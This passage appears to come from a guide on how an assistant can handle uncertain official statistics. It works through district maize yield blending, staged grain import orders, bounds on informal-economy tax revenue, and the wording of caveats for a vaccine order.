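The official also wants to know which districts will need grain. The table lists a yield for each one, but the survey cut only a few plots in each district. Suppose that true district yields vary around the national average of 2.0 tonnes per hectare with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.6. The assistant could use each district's own figure, use the national average everywhere, or blend the two. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, shows how well each choice does:

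| Yield used for each district | Mean squared error | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| The district's own figure | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| The national average | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Best blend: 20 percent own figure, 80 percent national average | 0.072 | 0.27 |

Using the national average for every district ignores the real differences between them but still halves the typical error. The best weight for a district's own figure is the variance of true yields divided by the total variance, or 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2. A district that reports 3.0 tonnes per hectare therefore gets a blended estimate of 2.2.

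This matters most for the districts at the bottom of the table. With 36 districts, the lowest reported yield will typically be about 0.6 tonnes per hectare, which looks like a disaster. The blended estimate for that district is about 1.7. An official who relied on the reported yields would send most of the grain to districts that mainly had unlucky samples. If the districts have similar areas under maize, blending doesn't change the estimated total harvest, so the import order stays the same size.

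The assistant can estimate the weight from the survey. Differences between plots within a district show that the measurement error has a variance of about 0.36. The reported district yields have a variance of 0.45, which leaves 0.09 for the true yields. With only 36 districts, that 0.09 is a rough estimate and could easily be off by 0.1. The weight doesn't have to be exact, though, because with any weight between 0 and 0.4 the blend does at least as well as the national average alone.

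Ignoring district detail is harder to justify as measurement improves. If the survey cut four times as many plots, the measurement error would fall to 0.3, and a district's own figure would be as accurate as the national average. The best blend would then weight the two equally and have a mean squared error of 0.045.

Blending can also hide a real disaster. If a flood destroyed the crop in one district, the district's very low yield is correct, and blending would replace it with a figure close to normal. Before blending, the assistant should ask the official about floods, pests and local droughts, and leave any affected district out of the blend.

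### How noise flattens a relationship

The official's rainfall data could help predict the harvest, but random error in an explanatory variable makes its effect look smaller than it is. The fitted slope is the true slope times the share of the variance in recorded rainfall that comes from true rainfall. If the variance of the noise is half that of true rainfall, that share is 1 ÷ 1.5, so the estimated effect is only 67 percent of the true one.

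For example, suppose each 100 millimetres of missing rain lowers the yield by 0.3 tonnes per hectare, but the model would estimate the loss at 0.2. If good weather stations measured this year's rainfall at 100 millimetres below normal, the model understates the loss by 0.1 tonnes on each of 1.4 million hectares, a total of 0.14 million tonnes, which is most of the import gap. But if this year's rainfall figure is as noisy as the old ones, the flatter slope gives the better forecast, because part of the reported drought is probably noise.

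*Estimating the direct and indirect effects of improved seed adoption on yields* (2025) measured this kind of shrinkage in Ethiopia by comparing farmers' reports of their maize variety with DNA tests of the seed. Many farmers were growing improved varieties without knowing it, and errors in the reports lowered the estimated yield gain by 25 percent. A true gain of 400 kilograms per hectare would appear as 300. A ministry relying on such reports to choose between subsidising seed and importing maize would undervalue the seed.

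Random error in the harvest figures doesn't flatten the slope. In Uganda, Lobell and colleagues fitted their satellite model once to the full harvests and once to the noisier crop cuts, and the two versions predicted full harvests almost equally well. Systematic error has a less predictable effect. In the case of plot size, it created a relationship that disappeared with better measurement.

For the import plan, the assistant should probably leave out rainfall unless the country has good weather stations, and mention a known drought separately.

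### When a simpler model is not enough

A simpler model, such as a three-year average, does not remove any systematic error in the ministry's figures. If the error were as large as Malawi's in 2006/7, the true harvest would be about 1.7 million tonnes rather than 2.8 million, and the gap would be 1.3 million rather than 0.2 million.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid the doubtful figure. Customs officers weigh imports, so if recent imports had kept maize prices steady, their three-year average would estimate the gap without a harvest figure or a subtraction. If the true gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.15 million tonnes, this estimate has a typical error of about 0.17 million. The harvest calculation has a typical error of 0.22 million if the 10 percent is an 80% margin. But past imports also depend on what the government could afford. If it had capped imports in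 two of the three years to save foreign currency, the average would be too low, and the assistant would have to go back to the harvest figures.

A more detailed model can do better if it includes the measurement error. Fay–Herriot models, which statisticians use to make estimates for small areas, blend each district's own figure with a prediction from other data instead of with the national average. If satellite images explained half of the true variance between districts, the mean squared error of the best blend would fall from 0.072 to 0.040. Half is optimistic, given the evidence from smallholder farms. *On the use of satellite information to estimate agricultural carbon footprint* (2026), which applies these models to farm emissions, cites a criticism that the field has no rigorous way to measure the uncertainty added by combining sources. The gain could therefore be smaller than calculated.

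*Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation* combines crop cuts with photographs of fields. A vision model estimates yields from the photographs, and the crop cuts correct its average error. For example, if the model estimates an average of 2.3 tonnes per hectare across 1,000 fields, but its estimates average 0.3 tonnes too high on the 50 fields that also have crop cuts, the corrected average is 2.0. In large samples, the method guarantees an average that is unbiased and no noisier than one from the crop cuts alone, however poor the vision model is. The guarantee assumes the crop cuts are accurate, so if they are too high, the corrected average will be too.

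These methods need crop cuts and someone to check the model. An assistant that has only the official's table should use the national average for the total and a simple blend for the districts.

### Two orders instead of one

With the simpler model, the estimated gap still ranges from −0.08 to 0.48 million tonnes. The ministry can reduce the expected cost of a wrong estimate by ordering in two stages. Suppose each surplus tonne of imports costs $60 in storage and resale losses, and each missing tonne costs $300 in emergency supplies. If the ministry could order only once, it would plan for the 83rd percentile of the gap (300 ÷ (300 + 60)), which is about 0.4 million tonnes if the 10 percent margin is an 80% interval.

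A second order changes this. If faster shipping makes each tonne in the second order cost $40 more, then buying a tonne now saves $40 if the country turns out to need it and wastes $60 if not. A tonne is therefore worth buying now only if the chance that the country will need it is above 60 percent, which gives a first order of about 0.15 million tonnes. That assumes the ministry will know the true harvest before it places the second order. It won't know exactly, so 0.2 million tonnes is a sensible first order.

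The assistant could propose this plan:

- On 1 May, order 0.2 million tonnes.
- During the harvest in May and June, take crop cuts across the country and measure the plots with GPS. Finish the new estimate by 31 August.
- By 15 September, order another 0.28 million tonnes if the new estimate is below 2.7 million tonnes. Ships take three months, so the grain arrives before the lean season begins in January.

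The trigger is closer to 2.8 million tonnes than to 2.52 million because a missed shortage costs more than a false alarm. Failing to place the second order costs about $73 million more than placing it if the harvest is 2.52 million tonnes, while an unnecessary second order costs $28 million if the harvest is 2.8 million. With an 80 percent margin of 5 percent on the new estimate, the trigger would miss about 5 percent of the bad harvests and cause an unnecessary order in about 18 percent of the 2.8-million-tonne harvests.

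The table compares the average extra cost of three plans, relative to a ministry that knew the harvest in advance:

| Plan | Harvest of 3.08 million tonnes | Harvest of 2.8 million | Harvest of 2.52 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0.2 million once | $12 million | $0 | $84 million |
| Order 0.4 million once | $24 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| Order 0.2 million, then 0.28 million if the trigger is met | $12 million | $5 million | $15 million |

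Subtracting 2.8 from 3.0 would give the official the single order of 0.2 million, which does very badly if the harvest is poor. The staged plan costs less than the larger single order in all three cases, not counting the cost of the new survey.

The plan could fail if the new survey has a systematic error of its own. Dorward and Chirwa cite a review by Malawi's census team in which crop cuts tended to overstate yields by around 30 percent. Even a 15 percent overstatement would make a harvest of 2.52 million tonnes look like 2.9 million, and the ministry would not place the second order. The plan should therefore have a second trigger that doesn't depend on the survey, such as an August maize price more than 20 percent above normal for the season. Prices can also rise for other reasons, including fuel costs and export demand, so the official should check for those before ordering.

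Alonso also recommended continuous revision, arguing that feedback is especially valuable when uncertainty is high. But a staged plan needs someone to revise it. If nobody at the ministry is responsible for the September decision, the larger single order is safer.

### Comparison with robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts test several plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, instead of finding the best plan for one forecast. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails and then change the plan to cope with them, which often results in a plan in stages.

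The cost table is a small version of this, with three plans and three harvests. A full analysis would also vary the need for maize, the world price, the shipping time and the accuracy of the trigger. It might show, for example, that the staged plan beats the single order of 0.4 million tonnes in a bad year as long as the trigger misses fewer than about 18 percent of such years. The official can judge whether the new survey is that reliable without estimating how likely a bad harvest is. The analysis would also show that the staged plan fails if ships take five months instead of three, because the grain would arrive in the middle of the lean season.

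The planning figure is quicker to calculate and works well when the assistant can justify a probability, such as one based on the survey's past errors. Robust decision making suits a case like Malawi's, where the estimates for one year differed by a factor of more than two and any probability would be mostly guesswork. Its results still depend on which futures the analysts include. All three plans in the table look reasonable when the worst harvest considered is 2.52 million tonnes, but none comes close to filling a gap of 1.3 million tonnes.

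An assistant can do a small version of this in a few seconds, and should include at least one harvest far outside the survey's stated margin. The ministry's plan could include asking suppliers in May how much more than 0.28 million tonnes they could deliver by December. It could also list the donors and neighbouring governments to contact in September if prices rise sharply.

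## Declining a precise number: a tax plan for the informal economy

The food ministry could expect a better harvest figure by the end of August, but a finance ministry that wants to tax street traders and unregistered workshops may never get a good figure for what they earn. Say an official asks an assistant how much a new 10 percent tax on the informal economy would raise next year, so that the budget can include it. For many countries the assistant will find several estimates of the informal economy's size, some of which differ by a factor of three. It also has to guess how many traders would pay. The assistant should decline to give a single revenue figure and should instead draw up a budget that works without one.

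### What counts as informal

The informal economy usually means legal work and trade outside the rules on registration, tax and employment. It includes a woman who sells tomatoes at the roadside and earns too little to owe tax, and who therefore evades none. Few people would include the practice of a registered dentist who evades tax by hiding half of its fees. A heroin dealer's trade is excluded because it is illegal, and a ministry cannot plan to tax it.

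Many estimates mix these groups. *Reflections on the Meaning and Measurement of Unobserved Economies* (Feige, 2015) separates them by the rule that people break, and notes that experts have not agreed on a definition of "informal". *Long-Run Estimates of the Global Informal Economies and New Insights* (Asllani, Dell’Anno and Schneider, 2024) counts only legal production that people deliberately conceal to avoid tax, which would leave out the tomato seller. The finance ministry needs to know how much income the new tax would legally apply to, and none of these definitions matches that.

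The assistant also has to check whether official GDP already includes an estimate, because statistical offices add some hidden production to GDP. *Rebasing of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a report by Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, puts the informal sector at 42.5 percent of official GDP, so adding that amount to GDP would count it twice.

### Counting workers and cash

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, estimates informal work from labour force surveys, which ask people about their jobs. Asllani and colleagues point out that people may not admit to undeclared work, and that each survey captures only one moment. Surveys also count workers, while a tax plan requires estimates of their income. If 60 percent of workers are informal, they produce 43 percent of output if each produces half as much as a formal worker, but only 27 percent if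 each produces a quarter as much.

The currency demand method estimates the size of the hidden economy from excess cash, which is the cash people hold beyond what they would hold if taxes were low. It assumes that people pay cash for whatever they want to hide. Suppose official GDP is 100 and excess cash is 4. The hidden economy is 20 if each unit of cash supports 5 units of income a year, and 40 if it supports 10. Feige warns that small changes in this assumption, or in assumptions about hoarding and the use of foreign currency, change the results radically.

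### How MIMIC estimates a hidden quantity

The best-known international estimates come from a model called MIMIC, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It infers the size of the hidden economy from things that presumably cause it and things that presumably reveal it:

1. The researcher picks causes, such as the tax burden and self-employment, and indicators, such as cash holdings and official GDP.
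2. The model assumes that the causes drive a hidden quantity h, and that h drives the indicators: h = a₁ × tax burden + a₂ × self-employment + error, cash = b₁ × h + error, and GDP = b₂ × h + error.
3. Software finds the values of a and b that best reproduce the correlations in the data. But h has no unit, so doubling h and both a's while halving both b's fits the data equally well. The researcher therefore fixes one b, usually at 1 or −1.
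4. The a's and each year's causes then give an index of h.
5. An outside estimate for one year, often from a currency demand model, turns the index into a share of GDP.

The last step uses this formula: size in year t = (index in year t ÷ index in 2000) × outside estimate for 2000. If the index rises from 50 in 2000 to 55 in 2010, an outside estimate of 20 percent gives 22 percent for 2010, and one of 50 percent gives 55 percent. The model contributes only the 10 percent rise, and the level comes entirely from the outside estimate.

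Even the rise depends on where the index's zero is set. An index that falls from −50 to −55 appears to rise by 10 percent when the researcher divides the second value by the first. Adding 100 to both values turns this into a fall of 10 percent, and adding 200 turns it into a fall of about 3 percent. Two outside figures from different years would determine both the level and the zero, but they would have to be reliable.

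Something like this may have happened in 2010. Feige writes that Schneider, Buehn and Montenegro first reported that nearly all of 162 shadow economies had grown between 1999 and 2007, then issued a revised paper in which nearly all had shrunk. They blamed a sign error in the calibration. The only other clue Feige found was a new sentence, in an existing footnote, about adding a positive constant to the index.

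### The dispute over MIMIC

*Shadow Economies Around the World* (Medina and Schneider, 2018) combines MIMIC with currency demand to estimate that the shadow economy averaged 31.9 percent of GDP in 158 countries between 1991 and 2015. The estimates range from 7.2 percent in Switzerland to 62.3 percent in Bolivia. The study is an IMF working paper, so its figures are Medina and Schneider's, not official IMF statistics.

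The economist Trevor Breusch had already re-examined three earlier MIMIC studies and concluded, in *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models*, that the method was unfit for the purpose. In a separate paper on one of the three, a study of Canada, he found that small changes to the software's starting values gave radically different results. Feige reports that the researchers who did the Canadian study accepted the criticism and gave up their specific estimates.

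Breusch also objected to the choice between 1 and −1 in the third step. Switching from one to the other reverses the estimated effect of every cause, so a model in which higher taxes enlarge the hidden economy becomes one in which they shrink it. In *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models* (2006), Dell'Anno and Schneider defended their choice by arguing that the opposite sign contradicts well-known theory. Feige replied that theories of tax evasion leave the effect of higher taxes unclear or predict the reverse. Choosing a sign from theory is reasonable, but the model can't then be used as evidence for that theory.

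Feige also compared Schneider's estimates with those of national statistical offices. Schneider's should have been smaller, because his definition includes only part of what the offices try to measure. But in the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe, his were two and a half times as large on average. For Ukraine, Schneider's estimate was 55.9 percent of GDP and the statistical office's was 18.0 percent. The offices' figures are uncertain too. In four countries that published two estimates, the one based on output was about twice the one based on spending.

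Schneider called Feige's criticism "quite unfair" in a published reply, and later versions of the method have tried to fix some of its problems. Medina and Schneider (2020), in *Shedding Light on the Shadow Economy*, checked a modified model against satellite data on night-time lights and figures from 23 statistical offices, and reported similar results. *A Comparison of Different Methods of Estimating the Size of the Shadow Economy* describes a double-counting problem in MIMIC and proposes a correction that brings the estimates close to those from company surveys. Asllani and colleagues set the level of their estimates with data from the ILO and national accounts, and accept that any figure for the informal economy is "merely an estimate at best".

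These changes probably make the newer estimates better than the ones Feige examined, but a model that takes its level from national accounts can't be used to confirm that level. Asllani and colleagues cite a margin of error of 10 to 15 percent between methods, and Feige found no explanation of how Schneider had arrived at a similar margin. The two figures for Ukraine differ by a factor of three, so an assistant shouldn't base an interval on that margin.

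### How far official GDP can move

Official totals can change a great deal when statisticians start to measure small businesses properly. The table shows four revisions by Ghana and Nigeria.

| Revision | Year of the GDP figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 2010 | – | More than 60 percent |
| Ghana, later revision | 2017 | 25 percent |
| Nigeria, 2014 | 2013 | 89 percent |
| Nigeria, 2025 | 2019 | 41.7 percent |

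Ghana's old figures had missed about $13 billion of economic activity, according to The Conversation's *Studying Africa by numbers can be misleading*. The second Ghanaian figure comes from Bloomberg's *Ghana's Economy Is Now 25% Bigger After Data Overhaul*. Informal businesses account for only part of these increases. *Implications of Rebasing of The GDP for Growth Job Creation* (2020), from Nigeria's planning ministry, lists better data on the informal sector as one reason for that country's 2014 revision, along with new industries, new methods and a finer classification. In 2025, better data on informal real estate helped the real estate industry overtake crude oil and gas.

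The 2014 revision raised Nigeria's measured growth as well as its estimated GDP. The newspaper BusinessDay reports that the GDP estimate rose by 59.5 percent for 2010 and 89.2 percent for 2013. Its figures imply that the economy grew by about 19 percent in dollars between those years on the old basis and by 41 percent on the new one.

Raising the estimate of GDP doesn't bring in any more tax. If a government collects 10 when GDP is estimated at 100, and statisticians then revise the estimate to 189, the government still collects 10, and its tax ratio falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. A planner who applied the old ratio to the new estimate would expect 18.9 in revenue, but the government would collect only 10.

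### A ninefold range

Suppose the official's country has an official GDP of 100 and an informal sector of between 20 and 60, a range similar to the gap between Ukraine's two figures. The tax rate is 10 percent, and compliance, the share of the tax due that people pay, could be from 10 to 30 percent. Revenue from the informal sector is its size × tax rate × compliance, so it could be as low as 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 or as high as 60 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.8, nine times as much.

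The official may ask for the middle of that range, which could mean several different figures. Halfway between 0.2 and 1.8 is 1.0. Multiplying the middle size by the middle compliance rate gives 40 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8. A third candidate is 0.6, which is three times the lowest figure and a third of the highest. The data give no reason to prefer any of these.

A 95% interval has the same problem, because the assistant would have to invent the probabilities. Even if it guesses that every value within each range is equally likely, it must still decide how size and compliance are related. A large informal sector might reflect weak tax collection, and so low compliance. Or it might be large because it includes bigger firms with premises and bank accounts, which the tax office can find more easily, and so compliance would be higher. The table shows the results if the two are unrelated or perfectly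 linked. Its last column gives the planning figure, which is the 20th percentile, assuming that a revenue shortfall does four times as much harm as unexpected revenue of the same size.

| Assumption | 95% interval for revenue | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|
| Size and compliance are unrelated | 0.30 to 1.54 | 0.50 |
| Compliance is high if the sector is large | 0.22 to 1.74 | 0.39 |
| Compliance is low if the sector is large | 0.61 to 0.80 | 0.67 |

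An official who saw only the last row would think the revenue was fairly certain. A programme that cost 0.6 would look affordable from that row but not from the other two.

### Bounds instead of probabilities

The economist Charles Manski received a prize for his decades of work on problems like this one. In his *Acceptance speech*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which disappears in large samples, from identification problems, which come from poor data and a limited understanding of the situation. More data of the same kind don't solve an identification problem, but researchers can often find bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data and some credible assumptions. Unlike an interval, bounds don't give a probability for the values between them.

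Suppose the ministry asks 1,000 traders whether they would pay the tax. Only 600 answer, and 120 of those say yes. Compliance is 12 percent if none of the 400 who didn't answer would pay, and 52 percent if all of them would. Asking 100,000 traders wouldn't narrow that range if the same share didn't answer. The usual approach is to assume that the 400 resemble the 600, which gives exactly 20 percent.

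Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, recommends starting with the weakest assumptions and then showing what each stronger one adds. Here the ministry could assume that people who avoid a tax survey are no more likely to pay than people who answer it. That seems credible, and it narrows the bounds to between 12 and 20 percent. The official can see which assumption did the narrowing and reject it if it seems wrong. (All of this takes the answers at face value, although some traders who say yes won't pay.)

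Manski uses "incredible certitude" to describe exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. Among other harms, it makes research look pointless. If the ministry plans as though it knows revenue will be 0.8, it has no reason to pay for a pilot.

### What the assistant delivers

The assistant should first give the official the bounds of 0.2 and 1.8, with the ranges for size and compliance that produce them. It can then list the conclusions that hold at both ends:

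- The tax won't pay for a programme that costs 2 percent of GDP.
- If existing taxes raise 15, the new one adds at most 12 percent, so the ministry shouldn't move its best collectors away from the existing taxes.
- A collection system that costs 0.1 a year would pay for itself. One that costs 0.5 might not.

These conclusions are only as reliable as the ranges behind them. If half the sector's output came from people who earn too little to owe the tax, all the revenue figures would halve, and the cheaper collection system would do no better than break even at the low end of the revenue range.

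The third part of the plan is a pilot that measures compliance. The ministry could introduce the tax in 20 of its 200 districts, chosen at random, and send inspectors to estimate what a sample of traders owe and compare it with what they pay. If compliance were 20 percent, national revenue would be between 0.4 and 1.2, which is still a threefold range because nobody knows the size of the sector.

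The pilot should therefore also record the money collected, because the ministry can scale that up without knowing the sector's size. Suppose the districts are similar in population and the 20 in the pilot collect an average of 0.003 each, with a standard deviation of 0.002. All 200 districts would then collect about 0.6 in total, with an 80% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But officials may try harder in a pilot than they would nationally, and traders may move their stalls across a district border to avoid the tax. Manski encourages such experiments but calls them "far from a panacea".

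Finally, the assistant can write a budget that doesn't depend on the new revenue. Salaries and other permanent spending stay within the 15 from existing taxes, which also have to cover the pilot. The new money goes to a ranked list of one-off projects, such as clinic repairs for 0.2 and then a road for 0.4, and each project starts only once its money has arrived. If the ministry instead budgeted for 0.8 in new revenue and collected only 0.2, it would have to cut almost 4 percent of its spending partway through the year.

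### When a budget needs one number

A finance official could object that a budget has a line for each tax and the line needs a number. Economists who advise governments often make the same point. Manski retells a story in which an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson replied that ranges were for cattle and asked for a number. Manski finds little evidence that people can't cope with uncertainty, but accepts that accounts need agreed figures. The United States, for example, needs a single population count for each state to divide seats in Congress. Manski accepts such figures if whoever produces them describes them as estimates and explains their limits. The board that sets American accounting standards calls for the same in its conceptual framework.

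A labelled placeholder is right when the law or the budget form requires a number, provided that no spending, hiring or borrowing depends on it and all its readers will see the label. The label should give the bounds and the date on which a pilot result will replace the figure.

Minimax regret, one of the decision rules Manski discusses, can help choose the placeholder because it requires bounds and estimates of harm but no probabilities. The rule is to choose the number whose worst possible error does the least harm. If missing revenue is four times as harmful as unexpected revenue, the most harm a budget figure s can do is 4 × (s − 0.2) if revenue falls short and 1.8 − s if it exceeds the budget. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at s = 0.52. But with a list of projects ready to start, unexpected revenue does very little harm. If it does only a tenth of the harm assumed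 above, the answer falls to 0.24. The assistant could therefore enter 0.2, the lower bound, and plan to spend any revenue above it on the listed projects.

If the official asks for the assistant's best guess, refusing to give one would be evasive. The assistant can guess between 0.6 and 0.8, but add that this is a hunch and that the ministry shouldn't commit money based on it.

### When a wide interval is enough

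The assistant can decide whether to give a precise number by recalculating the planning figure under several assumptions that the data can't rule out. If they all lead to much the same plan, it should give an interval and a planning figure. Otherwise, it should decline to give a precise number.

The vaccine plan passes this test. Its two uncertain inputs were the number of infants and the survey's coverage figure. Whether their errors are assumed to be unrelated, fully reinforcing or fully offsetting, the planning figure stays between about 23,200 and 26,100 children, a difference of 12 percent. In the tax plan, changing the same assumption moves the planning figure from 0.39 to 0.67, a difference of about 70 percent, which determines whether the ministry can afford the programme that costs 0.6.

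The assistant can calculate an interval from a record of past errors, even if the range is wide. For example, a ministry's forecasts of oil revenue might have missed by as much as half in either direction over 30 years. The record shows how often misses of each size occur, so the assistant can use it as long as conditions haven't changed much. The informal economy has no such record, because nobody ever learns its true size.

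An assistant could misuse the test by inventing extreme assumptions until the plans differ, and so decline every difficult question. To prevent this, each assumption should have some support, such as a published estimate or a specific reason like the two given for linking size and compliance. The assistant should also state at least two assumptions and show the plan that follows from each, so that the official can reject one. It should repeat the test when new data arrive. If the pilot gives an interval of 0.5 to 0.7 and the official sees no reason to expect a different result nationally, the assistant can put a planning figure in next year's budget.

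## Wording the warning and delivering the plan

An assistant that has a plan and knows which doubt matters still has to explain both to someone who may read only the first line. Suppose a district officer's table lists 10,000 infants and 9,900 third doses of DTP vaccine, and the officer asks how many doses to order to vaccinate every infant next year. The infant total is a projection from the 1984 census. Nine neighbouring districts counted their infants last year and found 2 to 45 percent more than projected, though only one found more than 36 percent.

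If the officer's district resembles the other nine, there is a 1 in 10 chance that its excess is smaller than all of theirs and a 1 in 10 chance that it is larger than all of theirs. The smallest and largest of those nine counts therefore give an 80% interval, which is 30,600 to 43,500 doses at three doses per infant, leaving out wastage. If a missing dose does four times as much harm as a spare one, the planning figure is the 80th percentile, which is the eighth-smallest count, or 40,800 doses.

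### The parts of a good reply

A good reply has five parts, in this order:

1. the plan
2. the figure it rests on
3. the named fault in that figure
4. the effect of the fault in the plan's own units, such as doses, children or dollars
5. the cheapest check that would settle the doubt

The plan comes first because the officer has to act on it even if they read nothing else. The warning should state the effect in the plan's units, such as "3,600 infants would get no vaccine," because percentages are easy to misread. If the true number of infants is 36 percent higher than the total, the total is 26 percent too low, and a busy reader can confuse the two percentages.

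*U-Lens* (2026), a study of long chatbot answers, points out that marking the uncertain parts still leaves users to decide which ones deserve attention and what to do next. An assistant that names one fault and one check makes both decisions for the user. If two or three faults are worth flagging, the assistant should flag each one next to the line of the plan it affects.

### Three replies to one request

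The silent reply builds on the infant total without comment:

| Sentence | Comment |
|---|---|
| "Order 30,000 doses of DTP vaccine." | Clear, but probably too few. |
| "That is three doses for each of your 10,000 infants." | Treats a projection as a count. |
| "Coverage is already 99 percent, so this year's outreach budget should be enough." | The most harmful sentence. The 99 percent comes from the same infant total. With 13,600 infants, coverage would be 73 percent. |

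The over-hedged reply has plenty of warnings but no flag:

| Sentence | Comment |
|---|---|
| "Please note that health data from developing countries may contain inaccuracies." | Judges the table by its country and gives the officer nothing to act on. |
| "You might need roughly 30,000 doses, although the true figure could be higher or lower." | Gives no direction, although all nine counts were higher. |
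| "Population totals, clinic reports and stock records can all contain errors." | Hides the fault that matters between two that nobody has found. |
| "Please verify all data with a qualified expert before making any decision." | Names no check. The officer may well be the expert. |

The good reply follows the five parts:

| Sentence | Comment |
|---|---|
| "Order 30,000 doses now, and ask the province to hold another 10,800 for you." | The plan. An officer who stops reading here is still fairly safe. |
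| "The first order gives three doses to each of the 10,000 infants in the ministry's total." | The figure. The official total stays in place. |
| "That total is a projection from the 1984 census, and all nine neighbouring districts that counted their infants last year found more than projected." | The fault, with the evidence for it and no blame. |
| "If your district is like them, there is an 80 percent chance that you need between 30,600 and 43,500 doses, so 30,000 would leave 200 to 4,500 infants without vaccine." | The effect, in doses and children. |
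| "Counting the infants in ten villages, about two weeks' work, would show how much of the reserve and how much extra outreach you need." | The check, with its cost. |

The silent and over-hedged replies both lead to an order for 30,000 doses, so the extra warnings mainly protect whoever wrote them. The good reply is about twice as long as the over-hedged one, but it changes the order.

### How readers react to stated uncertainty

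Agencies often fear that admitting a doubt will reduce public trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. One group saw only the number, a second also saw a range, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The small drop with the range could have been due to chance.

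Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of readers who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average reader who saw the range, and about 71 percent trusted it more than the average reader who saw the vague statement. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number.

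Adding only the word "estimated" did not make readers see the number as any less certain. Halving or doubling the range made no clear difference either, probably because readers had nothing to compare it with. An officer who sees "30,600 to 43,500 doses" might have the same trouble, which is another reason to mention the infants who would go without.

In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers saw an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust.

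Later results are mostly similar. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a COVID-19 hospitalisation rate. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and the vague statement lowered it by 0.26. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, some participants read a forecast of the coming week's deaths instead of a current figure. A range did not measurably lower trust in either the forecast or the current figure. This is encouraging for plans, because they depend on forecasts.

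Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. But *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports that a margin of error combined with plain language lowered trust in a Norwegian trial, though much less in an American one.

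Unlike a range, a flag concerns the quality of the source. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans an infographic on eye protection against COVID-19. Labelling the evidence as low quality reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations compared with no label. People who saw no label reacted much like those told the quality was high. An officer who gets the reply without a flag will therefore probably assume that the infant total is sound.

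Some loss of trust in the total of 10,000 is appropriate. The important outcome is whether the officer orders enough vaccine, but these studies mostly measured ratings, not decisions. Their participants were also members of the public, who may react differently from officials.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence labels, percentages and source notes for chatbot answers on 5,151 people. These had small effects on how people judged an answer, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. In interviews with eight users, some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Readers could take "Confidence: 80%" at the end of a plan in any of these ways, so the assistant should say what has an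 80 percent chance of being true.

### Probability words

Words such as "likely" are even less precise. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles older studies of how people read them. In one, people took "likely" to mean 72 percent on average. In another, the middle half of readings ranged from 55 to 85 percent. In the food import plan, a tonne of maize was worth buying early only if the chance of needing it was above 60 percent, so an official told that the country would "likely" need it could decide either way.

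Models also assign different probabilities to some of these words than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models assign a probability to each of 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave "possible" an average of about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people. If a model uses "possible" for an even chance of a shortage, the officer may take it as closer to one in three.

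*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested how models turn numbers into words. Nine models were given sets of 100 simulated risk estimates, for example for a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrases for the same input. Its likelihood phrases followed the numbers closely, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but its certainty phrases scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40 on certainty. All nine used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however closely the estimates agreed. Giving them the summary statistics did not help, so the models' difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

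The score also drops when a model leaves phrases unused, and GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57 under a different measure of uncertainty. Most of the other models were small. Even so, if a model uses "somewhat uncertain" for both a fresh count and a 42-year-old projection, the officer can't tell from the wording which to trust. The assistant should give the range, and use a probability word only with its number, as in "likely (about 70 percent)".

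### Difficult conversations

If an officer wants one number and no caveats, the assistant can give the planning figure, which already allows for the doubt: "40,800 doses (30,000 on the ministry's infant total)." Without the part in brackets, the officer would not know that the plan departs from the official total. The tax plan has no planning figure, so the assistant gives the lower bound instead, labelled as a placeholder.

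If the officer objects even to the brackets, the assistant can explain that mentioning uncertainty early may protect trust if a number has to change later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which a vaccine turned out to work less well than people had first heard. Trust in the government's representative fell less among those whose first message had mentioned uncertainty. Similarly, an officer who has to ask the province for another 10,800 doses in August may lose less trust if they mentioned the possibility in January.

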